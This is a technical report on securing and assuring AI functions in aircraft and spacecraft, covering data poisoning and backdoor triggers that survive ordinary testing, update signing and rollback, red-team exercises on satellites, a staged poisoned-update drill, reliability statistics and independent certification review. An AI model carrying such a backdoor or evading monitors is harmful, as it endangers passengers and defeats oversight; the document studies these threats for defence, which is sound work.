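The Aerospace Industries Association argued in February 2024 that existing standards might help secure an AI application on board but did not fully protect the aircraft. Attackers could tamper with the training data or the environment in which developers build the model, and the guidance then available did not protect against poisoned data. The association urged the joint EUROCAE and SAE working group to cover such attacks in the first issue of its AI standard.

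EASA discusses three kinds of attack in its 2024 concept paper. In *evasion*, small changes to the input cause large changes in the output, as with the slightly altered taxiway pictures in the study by Julian and colleagues. In *poisoning*, the attacker changes data to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. In an *oracle* attack, the attacker sends the model chosen inputs and studies its answers, often to prepare one of the other two attacks.

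Poisoning is hard to test for because the attacker can give the model a *backdoor*, a wrong response that it gives only when a particular trigger appears. The model may then pass every ordinary test. A trial on 50 aircraft would also go well if the trigger never appeared. Replaying recorded flights through the old and new versions has the same weakness, because they will agree on every picture without the trigger.

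EASA suggests a technique called STRIP for checking robustness against poisoning before a model enters service. STRIP blends a picture with others and measures how much the model's answers vary. The answers usually change for an ordinary picture but tend to stay the same for one that contains a trigger. STRIP therefore can't find a trigger unless the tester has a picture containing it. It was also designed for models that sort inputs into categories, so it would need adapting for a runway network that outputs a distance and an angle.

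An inhibit can work against a backdoor that nobody has found, because the monitor only has to detect that the aircraft is going the wrong way. EASA says that no known protection works in every case and that an AI system's security may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants these systems to fail safely under new kinds of attack. This makes the inhibit part of the security design, but only if the attacker can't compromise the monitor through the same update.

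### What a signature proves

To sign a package, the developer calculates a short fingerprint of its files, called a *hash*, and uses a secret key to produce a signature from it. Before installing the package, the vehicle recalculates the hash and uses a stored public key that matches the secret key to check it against the signature. The check fails if even one bit of the files has changed since signing.

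A valid signature shows that the files are unchanged (*integrity*) and that the signer had the developer's key (*origin*), but not that the model behaves well. Signing is the fourth of the six steps, so it protects only the last two, distribution and loading. If an attacker poisons the data, the developer may sign the resulting model in good faith, and every vehicle will accept it.

Signing each file separately also isn't enough, because the signatures don't show that the files belong to the same set. An attacker could combine a genuine old network with genuine new thresholds, and every signature would be valid. The developer can prevent this by signing one list that contains the fingerprint of every file and the edition of every manual. The vehicle would then accept only complete sets.

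Updating everything together also means that one bad package could replace the model and loosen the monitor. The developer could have separate teams sign the model and the monitor, using separate keys. The vehicle could also store an upper limit for each threshold in memory that ordinary updates can't change. An update could then make the monitor stricter but could not effectively switch it off.

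### Blocking old versions without preventing a rollback

An old update package normally keeps its valid signature for years, so a signature check won't stop an attacker from reinstalling one with a known weakness. The usual defence is to store a minimum version number in protected memory and never let it decrease. But a vehicle that raises its minimum to 7 when it installs version 7 will refuse version 6, even if version 7 is faulty and the operator needs to go back.

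There are several ways to keep a rollback possible:

| Approach | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate security number | The minimum rises only when an older version has a known security weakness | Somebody has to notice the weakness and raise the number |
| Delayed block | The vehicle accepts the previous version for a trial period | An attacker can reinstall that version during the same period |
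| Reissue | The developer signs the old model again as a new, higher version | This takes time and may need approval, and the old model now has a new name |
| Signed permission | A message allows one old package on named vehicles until a set date | The vehicle needs a clock that an attacker can't change, and the developer has another key to protect |

A security number separate from the version number seems the best starting point. Suppose version 6 fixed a security weakness in version 5. Version 5 has security number 1, and versions 6 and 7 both have number 2. A vehicle with a minimum of 2 can switch between versions 6 and 7 but cannot install version 5. For safety reasons, the A320 directives similarly allowed aircraft to return to standard L103+ but not to L103.

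A delayed block is riskier than it looks. In the earlier hypothetical fleet, where a rare fault first appeared after 50 days on average, a 30-day trial would have a 55% chance of ending before anyone saw the fault. The old version would then already be blocked when the operator needed it.

Sometimes the new version has a safety fault and the only earlier version has a security weakness. If the vehicle can fly safely without the function, the operator should inhibit it until a corrected version is ready. Otherwise the operator has to compare the two risks. Engineers may be able to estimate how often the fault will occur, but they can't predict whether or when someone will exploit the weakness. It helps to know what access an attacker would need, because a weakness that requires physical access to the avionics bay is easier to guard against for a month than one that someone can reach by radio.

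A spacecraft's fallback image usually has to be exempt from the checks that block old software versions, because the spacecraft may have nothing else to start from. An attacker who could make the normal image fail repeatedly might force the spacecraft to run its oldest software. Testers should therefore attack the fallback on a ground rig too, and check that operators can replace the fallback's keys during the mission.

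### Aviation's security rules

EUROCAE and its US partner RTCA publish the same guidance on the security of aircraft designs under different numbers. ED-202 (DO-326) sets out the process for dealing with deliberate electronic interference, and ED-203 (DO-356) gives the methods.

The newest edition of the process standard is EUROCAE's *ED-202B* (2024), which states that it replaces ED-202A of June 2014 and improves the discussion of *change impact analysis*, in which a developer works out how a modification affects security. That part is especially relevant to models that change often. The methods standard was still ED-203A in July 2026, when EUROCAE released a document answering common questions about it (Papageorgiou, 2026, *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*). EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security* had listed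 a change to ED-203A as a draft due in September 2025. EASA's guidance on compliance, AMC 20-42, recognised the older ED-202A along with ED-203A. An assessor should therefore ask which editions and changes a project has followed.

Those standards apply to the aircraft, while Europe's Part-IS rules apply to the organisations that design, build, operate and maintain it. Part-IS has covered design and production organisations since 16 October 2025, and airlines and maintenance organisations since 22 February 2026. It is therefore more relevant to a manufacturer's signing keys and the computers it uses to train the AI. A company that only supplies training images may hold no aviation approval, so an assessor should ask how the manufacturer checks the images it receives.

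The United States has no equivalent general rule in force. The FAA proposed one for large aircraft, engines and propellers on 21 August 2024 in *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). It was still a proposal according to GAO's July 2026 report. Until the rule is final, the FAA adds special conditions to individual designs. On 1 June 2026 it published a set for a Honeywell modification to the Boeing 757-200, according to *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026), a post on the commentator's blog Chemical Facility Security News.

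Under special conditions, the applicant assesses the risks and tests the protections, and the FAA approves the test plans and reviews the results. If airlines must also help keep the aircraft secure, GAO says they need an aircraft network security programme, which should prevent accidental or malicious changes to software. In 2024, Congress told the FAA to establish a process and timeline for regularly screening software-based systems for signs of compromise. Such checks could help find a bad model after installation, but only if they look for more than an invalid signature.

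### Refutation testing

ED-203A requires *refutation*, in which testers try to disprove the claim that a system is secure. *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives* (Butcher, 2021) distinguishes this from ordinary verification, where a tester checks that the system meets its security requirements. In refutation, the tester takes an attacker's perspective and looks for situations the requirements don't cover. ED-203A recommends doing the two separately.

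The standard has three refutation objectives. The team analyses the system for new vulnerabilities, then tests how exposed they are, and finally documents its plans and results and justifies any discrepancies. It can use five kinds of activity:

- penetration testing, in which testers try to break in
- fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of unusual inputs
- static analysis, which examines the source code without running it
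- dynamic analysis, which observes the software while it runs
- formal proof, which shows mathematically that certain errors can't occur

Butcher recommends combining these methods because each misses some errors. In his example, a set of tests meets the strictest code coverage standard normally used in avionics and finds nothing. When the tester runs the same tests again without resetting the software between them, a memory error appears. A test team that restarts the rig before every run could easily miss a similar error in an AI monitor or software loader. Some runs, including repeated failed attempts to install a package, should therefore follow one another without a restart.

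A team can also try to refute the claim that no false network output will take the aircraft past its safety limit. Adaptive stress testing can search for an output that does, but the team would need to change its scoring. The ordinary method penalises unlikely disturbances, but an attacker can choose them, so the score should instead reflect what the attacker can reach and how easily someone would notice. In the taxiing study, the likelihood score favoured a few larger changes to the picture, whereas an attacker might prefer many smaller ones because they are harder to see.

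The standard doesn't specify how much refutation is enough, and Butcher notes that even complete coverage of the code would not guarantee security. A team that finds nothing should report what access its attackers had, how long they worked and which methods they used. Finding nothing in two days of work from outside the aircraft is much weaker evidence of security than finding nothing in two months with the design documents and a copy of the model.

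### Attacks on real satellites

In April 2023 the European Space Agency (ESA) let a team from the French company Thales attack OPS-SAT, a small satellite on which outside teams could run software too risky for ordinary missions. Thales (2023) called it the first exercise of its kind in the world. The team secretly gained access to normally off-limits parts of the satellite, including the control layer. SatNews reported in *ESA oversees on-orbit cybersecurity demo* (2023) that the team then showed it could alter the camera's pictures and turn the satellite away from its normal direction.

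An AI model on board might use altered pictures as input. Operators on the ground could see the same false pictures and have no reason to intervene.

ESA's containment of the attack was as useful as the attack itself. ESA kept the whole experiment in OPS-SAT's temporary memory and reset that memory afterwards, which removed the compromised software and returned the satellite to a known state. The satellite also had a separate system that monitored its health and kept it recoverable. An attack that changed permanent memory would survive a restart, so the reset doesn't show that operators could recover from every attack. ESA also knew about the attack in advance, so its recovery doesn't show how quickly an unsuspecting team would have noticed.

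The US Air Force and Space Force turned a similar idea into a contest. In August 2023 five teams competed in the final of Hack-A-Sat 4 at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, and an Italian team, mHACKeroni, won. The teams attacked Moonlighter, a small satellite in orbit that was built for security exercises. Earlier finals had used equipment on the ground. In one task, the teams had to get around the satellite's restrictions, photograph a ground target and download the picture. The designers had separated the computer that the teams attacked from the systems that kept the satellite working.

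Both events involved conventional software, and neither tested whether a monitor could inhibit a compromised model or whether operators could restore an earlier one. The more recent CubeSat flight described by Hobbs and colleagues carried a neural network but did not involve an attack.

### A compromised-update exercise

A team can test the whole chain with a harmless substitute for a malicious model. The example design below uses the runway function on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, so no aircraft moves.

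Engineers simulate a poisoned model by adding a few lines of ordinary code after the network in the approved model. When a chosen test pattern appears in a picture, the code makes the reported position drift by 1 metre per second, as specified on the scenario card. Otherwise the model steers normally. Nobody has to train a model with a real backdoor, and engineers can inspect and remove the added code. But a reviewer would find this code more easily than a response hidden in the weights, so the exercise may overstate how well the team detects poisoning.

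The organisers mark the substitute by recording its fingerprint, which lets them find every copy later. An obvious label in the file would give the exercise away. They mix the substitute with other packages:

| Package | What it represents | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Approved update | A normal update | The rig installs it, and the monitor leaves it in control |
| Update changed after signing | Tampering during distribution | The rig refuses it and reports the attempt |
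| Genuine old version with a known weakness | An attacker's reinstallation | The rig refuses it |
| Approved earlier version | An authorised rollback | The rig installs it |
| Marked substitute with a valid test signature | Compromise of the data, training or build | The rig installs it unless a reviewer finds it first, the monitor inhibits it and the team restores the approved set |

The substitute package needs a valid signature. If the rig refused it for a bad signature, the team would learn that the signature check works but nothing about the inhibit or the rollback. The approved packages are just as important, because without them a loader that refused everything would get a perfect score.

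Only the organiser, a safety officer, the keeper of the test keys and the executive who authorised the exercise should know the details. The participants know that an exercise will take place during a certain three-month period, but not when or how. They include the people who review and load updates, watch for alerts and decide on a rollback. A code word lets anyone report a real emergency. The organiser should tell the regulator in advance and intercept any warning that participants try to send to airlines.

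The team measures five things:

| Measure | What the team records | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the substitute's entry into the chain until someone reports it | Nobody reports it, even after the monitor acts |
| Refusal to install | The response to each bad package, and whether the current version still works | A package that should fail gets in, or the rig has no usable version left |
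| Inhibit | Time from the first false position until the backup has control | The backup takes over after 3.5 seconds, or the simulated aircraft goes more than 5 metres off centre |
| Restoration | Time from the decision to roll back until every computer and spare has the approved set | Any copy of the substitute remains in use |
| Proof of the restored state | Time until an inspector confirms the files and behaviour | The inspector relies on the affected computer's own report |

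Several precautions keep the substitute from causing harm outside the rig. The rig has no connection to operational aircraft or their update servers, and the test key works only on the rig. The added code checks the rig's serial number and an expiry date before it does anything. The safety officer can stop the exercise at any time. Afterwards, the organisers account for and delete every copy of the substitute and destroy the test key.

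Proving that the system has been restored takes more checks after an attack than after an ordinary fault. Reading back the part number, as mechanics did in the A320 rollback, is not enough, because a compromised computer could display the correct number while running the wrong files. The inspector should read the memory with separate equipment, calculate the fingerprint of each file and compare it with the approved list. The team should then replay recorded pictures, including some with the test pattern, and check that the false drift has gone. Investigators need a copy of the affected memory before anyone erases it, or they may never learn how the substitute got in.

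The operator also has to work out how far back to roll the system. Suppose the developer released version 5 in February, version 6 in April and version 7 in July, and an attacker poisoned the training data in March. Even if only version 7 has misbehaved, version 6 may have the same backdoor. The operator should return to version 5, and the developer has to remove the poisoned data and block the attacker's access before training version 8.

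## How many trials are enough

A successful compromised-update exercise shows that a team can inhibit a bad model and restore the old one at least once. Assessors need many trials under the right conditions to estimate how often the control would fail, and no realistic number of trials is enough for the rarest failures.

### What a run of successes proves

If an inhibit fails on each demand with probability *p*, it works *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, the inhibit would still work on 100 demands in a row 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that *p* is below 1%.

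To claim that *p* is below a chosen value with 95% confidence, a team needs enough clean trials that a control at or above that value would produce such a run no more than 5% of the time. If α is that 5%, the number of trials is

*n* ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − *p*).

| Claim at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 10% of demands | 29 | 46 |
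| Fails on fewer than 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Fails on fewer than 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

For a small failure probability *p*, the number of trials needed without a failure is about 3 divided by *p*. The team has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a lucky run. If the team changes the design after a failure, the count normally starts again because the control is new.

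Eight trials without a failure support only the claim that a control fails on fewer than about 31% of demands. The CubeSat team ran eight hardware-in-the-loop tests, but eight tests of an inhibit would provide little evidence of its reliability.

Testing an automatic inhibit this many times is manageable in a simulator, where 2,995 runs of three minutes each take about six days. It is much harder when a person is the inhibit, because only each crew's first run counts. Showing a failure rate below 1% would therefore take 299 crews. If five crews take part, the top of the range GAMA recommends, and all respond in time, the test shows only that the failure rate is below about 45%.

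A full rollback exercise can take weeks, so a team might complete only a few a year. The team can repeat the loading step hundreds of times on a rig, but those trials don't measure how often people fail to identify the faulty version.

False interventions need a separate count. If an inhibit stays inactive during 299 landings in which the model steers safely, the team can claim a false intervention rate below 1% per landing. The inhibit never needed to act in those landings, so they provide no evidence about missed interventions.

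### Pooling different conditions

The formula assumes that the trials represent the demands the control will meet in service. Suppose a team runs 900 demands in clear daylight with no failures and 100 at night with five. The observed pooled failure rate is 0.5%, and the usual calculation puts the true rate below about 1.05% with 95% confidence.

If 30% of demands in service occur at night, the expected failure rate is

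0.7 × 0% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.5%.

That is three times the pooled rate and above the limit the team thought it had established. The calculation went wrong because only 10% of the trials took place at night.

Reweighting the trials corrects the average but leaves much of the uncertainty. Five failures in 100 night trials are consistent with a true night failure rate of up to about 10%, which would add 3 percentage points to the overall rate. More daylight trials would hardly narrow this range, so the team should use its remaining time for night trials.

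If the team sets a limit for each condition, it needs many more trials. Claiming a failure rate below 1% in each of ten conditions would require 2,990 trials without a failure, 299 per condition.

### When trials are not independent

Repeating a scenario in a deterministic simulator adds no information, because every run gives the same result. If the inhibit works on the first run, it will also work on the next 298, so all 299 runs count as one trial.

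Small random changes help, but runs of the same scenario usually still resemble one another. Suppose a team runs 30 scenarios ten times each without a failure. If all 300 runs were independent, they would support a failure rate below 1%. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, the team would effectively have 30 trials, which support only a rate below 9.5%. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, and the team can't tell where from successes alone. Runs can also be related because they share a camera, a calibration or a crew that has learned what to expect.

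The simplest solution is to draw a new combination of speed, weather, starting position and fault for every run, in proportion to how often each occurs in service. This requires knowing those proportions. Scenarios from a hazard analysis or an adaptive stress test must be counted separately, because the team chose them for being dangerous.

The formula also doesn't apply to a deliberate attack. Suppose one demand in 10,000 contains a pattern that always defeats the monitor. A team that runs 2,995 random demands has a 74% chance of never encountering the pattern. The team would then correctly report a low rate of random failure, even though an attacker who knows the pattern could use it on every landing.

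### Flight termination, a stop control with a required reliability

Regulations for commercial rocket launches set a reliability figure for a stop control, which is rare. The control, called a flight termination system, destroys a rocket or shuts down its engines if the rocket leaves its safe path. These systems are not AI, but an assessor of an AI inhibit can learn from the evidence manufacturers use to support the figure.

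The US rules are in Part 450 of the federal aviation regulations. Operators could keep working under older licences until 10 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations*. The required reliability depends on *conditional expected casualties*, the average number of people a failure would kill or seriously injure, however unlikely the failure is. If a failure could cause more than 0.01 casualties on average in areas the operator doesn't control, the rocket needs a highly reliable system under section 450.145.

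Section 450.145 requires a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence. An older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) set the same figure and required manufacturers to demonstrate it by analysis, using a statistically valid model of the system. Demonstrating it by testing alone would take 2,995 trials without a failure, which is impractical when each trial destroys a rocket.

The FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft, shows in more detail how the evidence fits together for a less demanding tier. This tier covers failures that would cause between 0.001 and 0.01 casualties on average, and the required reliability is 0.900 at 95% confidence. The FAA would accept that a manufacturer had met the figure if it followed the circular's requirements, which include:

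- design rules for components, and an analysis of every credible way the system could fail
- qualification tests, which expose sample components to harsher conditions than they should meet in flight
- acceptance tests, which check each component that will fly
- a test of the whole system before flight

The figure of 0.900 therefore comes from engineering judgement about what these measures achieve together, not from a count of successful terminations. This seems reasonable for explosives and batteries, whose failures engineers have studied for decades. Engineers have no comparable experience with monitors for neural networks, and the draft doesn't cover the software in an automated termination unit.

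Redundancy can let component tests support a high reliability figure. Suppose a rocket has two identical sets of destruct equipment, either of which can destroy it. If the design passes 99 independent tests, the team can claim that one set fails less than 3% of the time. If the sets fail independently, both fail less than 0.09% of the time, which meets the 0.999 requirement. But if a tenth of each set's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, the rate at which both fail could be about 0.37%, nearly four times the 0.1% limit. The draft describes redundancy and physical separation as common ways to reduce shared failures.

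Two other parts of the draft would suit an AI inhibit. The draft defines reliability as both terminating the flight when required and not destroying a healthy vehicle, so it covers missed and false interventions. It also requires the safety analysis to treat a termination system's reliability as zero if the system can't survive the conditions in which it may have to act. An assessor could similarly give an inhibit no credit in fog if its monitor can't work there.

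### The Starship flight of April 2023

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket with the Super Heavy booster for the first time, from Texas. The vehicle left its expected path, and its automated flight safety system issued a destruct command. The FAA confirmed in a letter to SpaceX that the vehicle broke up only after an "unexpected delay".

The letter doesn't give the length of the delay or its cause. O'Callaghan, a journalist at *Aerospace America*, put the delay at 40 seconds. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said it was nearly a minute. SpaceX stated that all the detonators had fired as expected. Musk said the explosives took too long to rupture the tanks and the rocket needed a much longer detonation cord. His explanation is plausible, but the FAA has not confirmed it in the letter or its public statement.

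SpaceX's final report on the accident listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the flight safety system, changes to the launch pad, and measures against leaks and fires. The FAA (2023) required SpaceX to complete every action that affected public safety, and to obtain a modified licence, before the next launch.

A test that ended when the detonators fired would have counted this flight as a success. Thousands of such tests would have given a very high reliability figure without showing whether the charges could break up a rocket of that size. A NASA official quoted by O'Callaghan says that a person typically takes three to five seconds to decide on termination, while an automated system takes milliseconds. Automation saved those few seconds, but Starship then tumbled for another 40 seconds, a delay that outweighed the time saved.

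### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion

For an airliner, the usual limit on catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody can demonstrate such a low rate by testing. To show it with 95% confidence, a team would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340 years with 1,000 test rigs running day and night.

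Launch regulation has a milder version of the same problem. SpARC, a committee that advises the FAA on launch and reentry rules, cites FAA guidance under which 87,000 flights without a failure would demonstrate a failure rate of 8 in a million at 50% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same formula gives about 374,000 flights. When SpARC wrote its report, the FAA had licensed just over 900 launches and 54 reentries. SpARC used the 87,000 figure to argue for looser rules, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that argument.

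Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a clean record predicts if engineers know nothing else about the system. If every value of *p* seems equally likely at the start, the probability that the next *m* demands succeed after *n* successes is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

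After 299 clean trials, the chance that the next 299 will also be clean is about 50%. To be confident that the system would handle a billion demands without failure, engineers would need to have seen it handle far more than a billion, or have strong evidence from another source.

Testing can still support more modest reliability claims, which may be enough for an inhibit that is rarely needed. The arguments of Butler, Finelli, Littlewood and Strigini apply when someone has to justify the extreme reliability figure for the whole vehicle. Engineers have four main replies to these arguments, and each relies on something the tests don't establish.

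### Architecture and proof

One way to reduce the number of trials is to test the model and its inhibit separately. If the model gives unsafe output on fewer than one landing in 10,000, and the inhibit fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, the combined rate is below one in 100 million, provided the failures are independent. About 30,000 failure-free trials of each could support these two figures, whereas testing the combination directly would take 300 million.

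The weak point is the assumption that the model and monitor fail independently. In the earlier example, fog disabled both. Butler and Finelli objected that a team would need about as much testing to establish independence as to measure the combined failure rate directly. Separate development doesn't guarantee independence. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs written by different programmers to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

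In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) favour relying on the system's architecture over assuring the model directly. They argue that very high confidence in a component requires a thorough understanding of how it works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore recommend several layers of guards, the last of them conventionally engineered, but concede that a guard may itself need AI to perceive its surroundings. The runway monitor on the scenario card might not need AI, because it uses satellite and inertial positions.

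If the guard is simple, engineers can also formally prove that its switch never connects two controllers at once and always follows the monitor's commands, for every possible sequence of inputs. No number of tests could establish that. But the proof covers only the logic and assumptions in the mathematical model, so it won't reveal a wrong threshold, a false position reading or a stuck relay. On Starship, for example, proving that the software issued the destruct command correctly would not have revealed that the detonation cord was too short.

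Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a way to combine a proof with test results, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Suppose a model gives unsafe output on one landing in 1,000, and engineers are 99% sure that the guard's design has no fault that could make it miss a demand. In the worst case, a faulty guard misses every demand. The probability of an unsafe landing is then at most

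0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000.

The calculation doesn't require showing that the model's errors and the guard's errors are independent, because it assumes that a faulty guard fails whenever the model does. Random hardware failures need a separate calculation. Justifying the 99% figure is harder, because it is a judgement about the proof, its assumptions and the people who checked them.

### Searching for rare failures

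Adaptive stress testing can find a rare failure but doesn't estimate how often it will occur. *Importance sampling* can do that. The team simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then gives each failure a weight to correct for this. If condition *x* has probability *f*(*x*) in service and *g*(*x*) in the test, the estimated failure rate over *N* runs is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*) over the runs that failed.

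Suppose violent gusts occur on one landing in 10,000. The team simulates 1,000 landings with such gusts, and the inhibit fails in 20. Weighting each failure by 1/10,000 and dividing the total by the 1,000 runs gives an estimate of two failures per million landings. With ordinary random runs, the team would need an average of 500,000 runs to see the first such failure.

The estimate includes only failures in violent gusts. A team that repeats the analysis may get the same low answer each time because it keeps leaving out the same kind of failure. The estimate also depends on the assumed frequency of violent gusts. If they actually occur on one landing in 2,000, the true failure rate is five times as high.

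*Splitting* works when a failure develops gradually. For an aircraft that has to stay within 5 metres of the centreline, the method could go as follows:

1. The team simulates 1,000 landings and records the fraction in which the aircraft gets 1 metre off centre.
2. It restarts 1,000 runs from the states those aircraft were in at that moment, with new random gusts and sensor noise, and records the fraction that reach 2 metres.
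3. It repeats this for 3, 4 and 5 metres, then multiplies the five fractions.

If a tenth of the runs reach the next distance each time, the estimated failure rate is one in 100,000 after 5,000 runs. Splitting saves much less time if the dangerous event is sudden. A monitor that freezes just as the model fails gives no warning at 1 or 2 metres that the simulator could use to start new runs. Like importance sampling, splitting also depends on a simulator that is accurate in the rare conditions, where engineers usually have the least real data to check it against.

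### Using evidence from before the tests

In a Bayesian analysis, engineers state how confident they are in the control before testing and use the results to update that confidence. They might base this initial confidence, called the *prior*, on a proof, a similar system's service record or an earlier version of the same monitor.

A cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, needs only a partial prior. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the inhibit fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. They want to be 95% confident that it fails on no more than 1%. The cautious assumption puts the remaining 10% of their belief just above 1%, because a control at that level is the unacceptable one most likely to pass the tests. After *n* clean trials, the odds that the control is acceptable are at least

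(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.99)ⁿ.

The engineers need odds of 19 to 1, which takes 76 clean trials. If they had started only 50% confident, they would need 296, almost as many as the 299 in the ordinary calculation. The prior can therefore replace about three quarters of the testing, so an assessor should examine it as carefully as the test results. The engineers should write down the prior before the first trial, or they may unconsciously choose one that gives the answer they want.

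Retraining the model makes earlier test results harder to use. Even if the monitor and switch are unchanged, the new model may make different mistakes, so the inhibit may be needed in a different mix of situations. Replaying recorded flights through both models can help engineers decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

Even with a prior, a few thousand trials can't establish the most extreme claims. If engineers start out 90% sure that a control fails on fewer than one demand in a billion, 3,000 clean trials raise their confidence by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point under the same cautious calculation. This is because a control that failed twice in a billion demands would almost certainly pass all 3,000 trials too.

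## What makes a review independent

The number of clean trials in a report is easier to check than the judgements behind it, such as which runs were void, how often fog occurs in service and how much confidence the monitor deserved before testing began. A developer who wants approval can favour the convenient answer each time without being dishonest. In an independent review, people whose opinions, tools and budget do not depend on the developer make these judgements.

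### Technical, managerial and financial independence

NASA requires *independent verification and validation* (IV&V) for the software on its most important projects. An outside team checks that the software meets its requirements and does what the mission needs. *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, divides the team's independence into three kinds, and a review can have two of them but lack the third.

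| Kind | What NASA requires | A review that lacks only this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The reviewers took no part in developing the system | An outside team with its own budget runs every test on the developer's simulator and misses whatever the simulator leaves out |
| Managerial | The reviewers have a separate chain of command and choose their own scope, methods and schedule | Skilled reviewers with secure funding report to the manager whose launch date they could delay |
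| Financial | Someone outside the development organisation controls the review budget | A separate team with its own tools runs out of money before the night tests |

NASA defines technical independence in terms of people. The example in the table extends the definition to tools, because a reviewer who had no part in development can still repeat the developer's mistakes by using the developer's simulator.

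A review's financial independence is often under the greatest strain when it is most needed. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (National Academies, 1993) describes outside checking by its orientation, scope and independence. The National Academies committee wanted managers to widen the scope when software changes were large and deadlines critical, but warned that critical deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to reduce it.

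### Checking by a colleague

The airborne software guidance DO-178C requires a mild form of independence. For certain objectives, someone other than the author, or a suitable tool, has to verify the work. At design assurance level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require this independence, compared with 5 of 62 at level C.

The verifier can be a close colleague of the developer and report to the same manager. That colleague may well catch a coding error that the developer keeps overlooking, but has no managerial or financial independence.

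A neural network's author is also less obvious. The person who selects the training pictures shapes the algorithm much as a programmer would, so it seems sensible to have someone else select the test pictures.

### Delegated approval and the 737 MAX

Regulators do not have enough staff to examine every document, so most delegate part of the work. In the United States, a manufacturer can hold an *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA), which lets a unit of its own employees approve work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA oversees the unit and keeps some approvals for itself.

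*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) gives the most detailed account of how this can go wrong. The FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls, including MCAS, the function that pushed the nose down before both crashes. None of the team's FAA members had worked on the original certification.

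The team concluded that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated about 40% of the certification plans at first and more as the project went on. It initially kept the safety documents for MCAS, then delegated those too.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing's delegated unit had about 1,500. The FAA office also had to approve the work the agency had not delegated. It had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with limited airworthiness experience. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate.

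The team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions for the FAA. An employee with a difficult question had to try to resolve it inside the company first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with FAA engineers on technical matters, but the employee then had to summarize the conversation for the delegated unit. Hiring more FAA engineers would not have fixed this weakness in managerial independence.

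### Whether reviewers saw the whole function

The FAA was not completely unaware of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information had reached separate groups in pieces, which made the function's implications hard to recognise:

- Boeing wrote many of the certification documents as revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them.
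- It later extended MCAS to lower speeds but did not update the certification plans to describe the change.
- The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The summary also arrived too late to influence the design.
- The draft operating manual lost its description of MCAS, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

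MCAS used the stabiliser in a new way, to change how the control column felt to the pilot. The team believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have required an issue paper, a document in which the agency and a manufacturer settle how a design will comply. That paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose. The team made this judgement after two crashes, and nobody can test it, but it identifies a specific question a better-informed reviewer would have asked.

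Certification rules for modified aircraft made it easier to miss problems in the aircraft as a whole. Manufacturers have to reassess only the parts they change and the parts those changes affect. The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process, and that it worked for individual changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects.

Updates to an AI function could create the same problem. On the scenario card for the runway function, the aircraft stays within its limit with 1.4 metres to spare. Suppose the developer submits three separate changes, a retrained network, a looser monitor threshold and a slower backup controller, and each uses up half a metre. Each change passes by itself, but together they take the aircraft over the limit. Reviewers should therefore compare each update with the last version they examined as a whole, as well as with the version immediately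 before it.

The FAA also appointed a board of independent safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the redesigned MCAS, according to its *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Such a board can supply skills that a regulator lacks, but it disbands when its task is over, so it won't review the next update.

### What changed in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 tightened the rules on delegation. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour. Airliner manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that operates a safety-critical function or changes the flight path without a command from the crew. This rule would clearly cover an AI steering function.

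The Act also requires the FAA to approve each new member of a delegated unit and prohibits manufacturers from interfering with members' work. These provisions deal with several of the problems on the 737 MAX, but the members still work for the manufacturer.

An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit and so reduced the opportunities for retaliation against members. However, managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of furloughs. Financial independence therefore concerns reviewers' salaries as well as the review's budget.

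### Delegation in 2026

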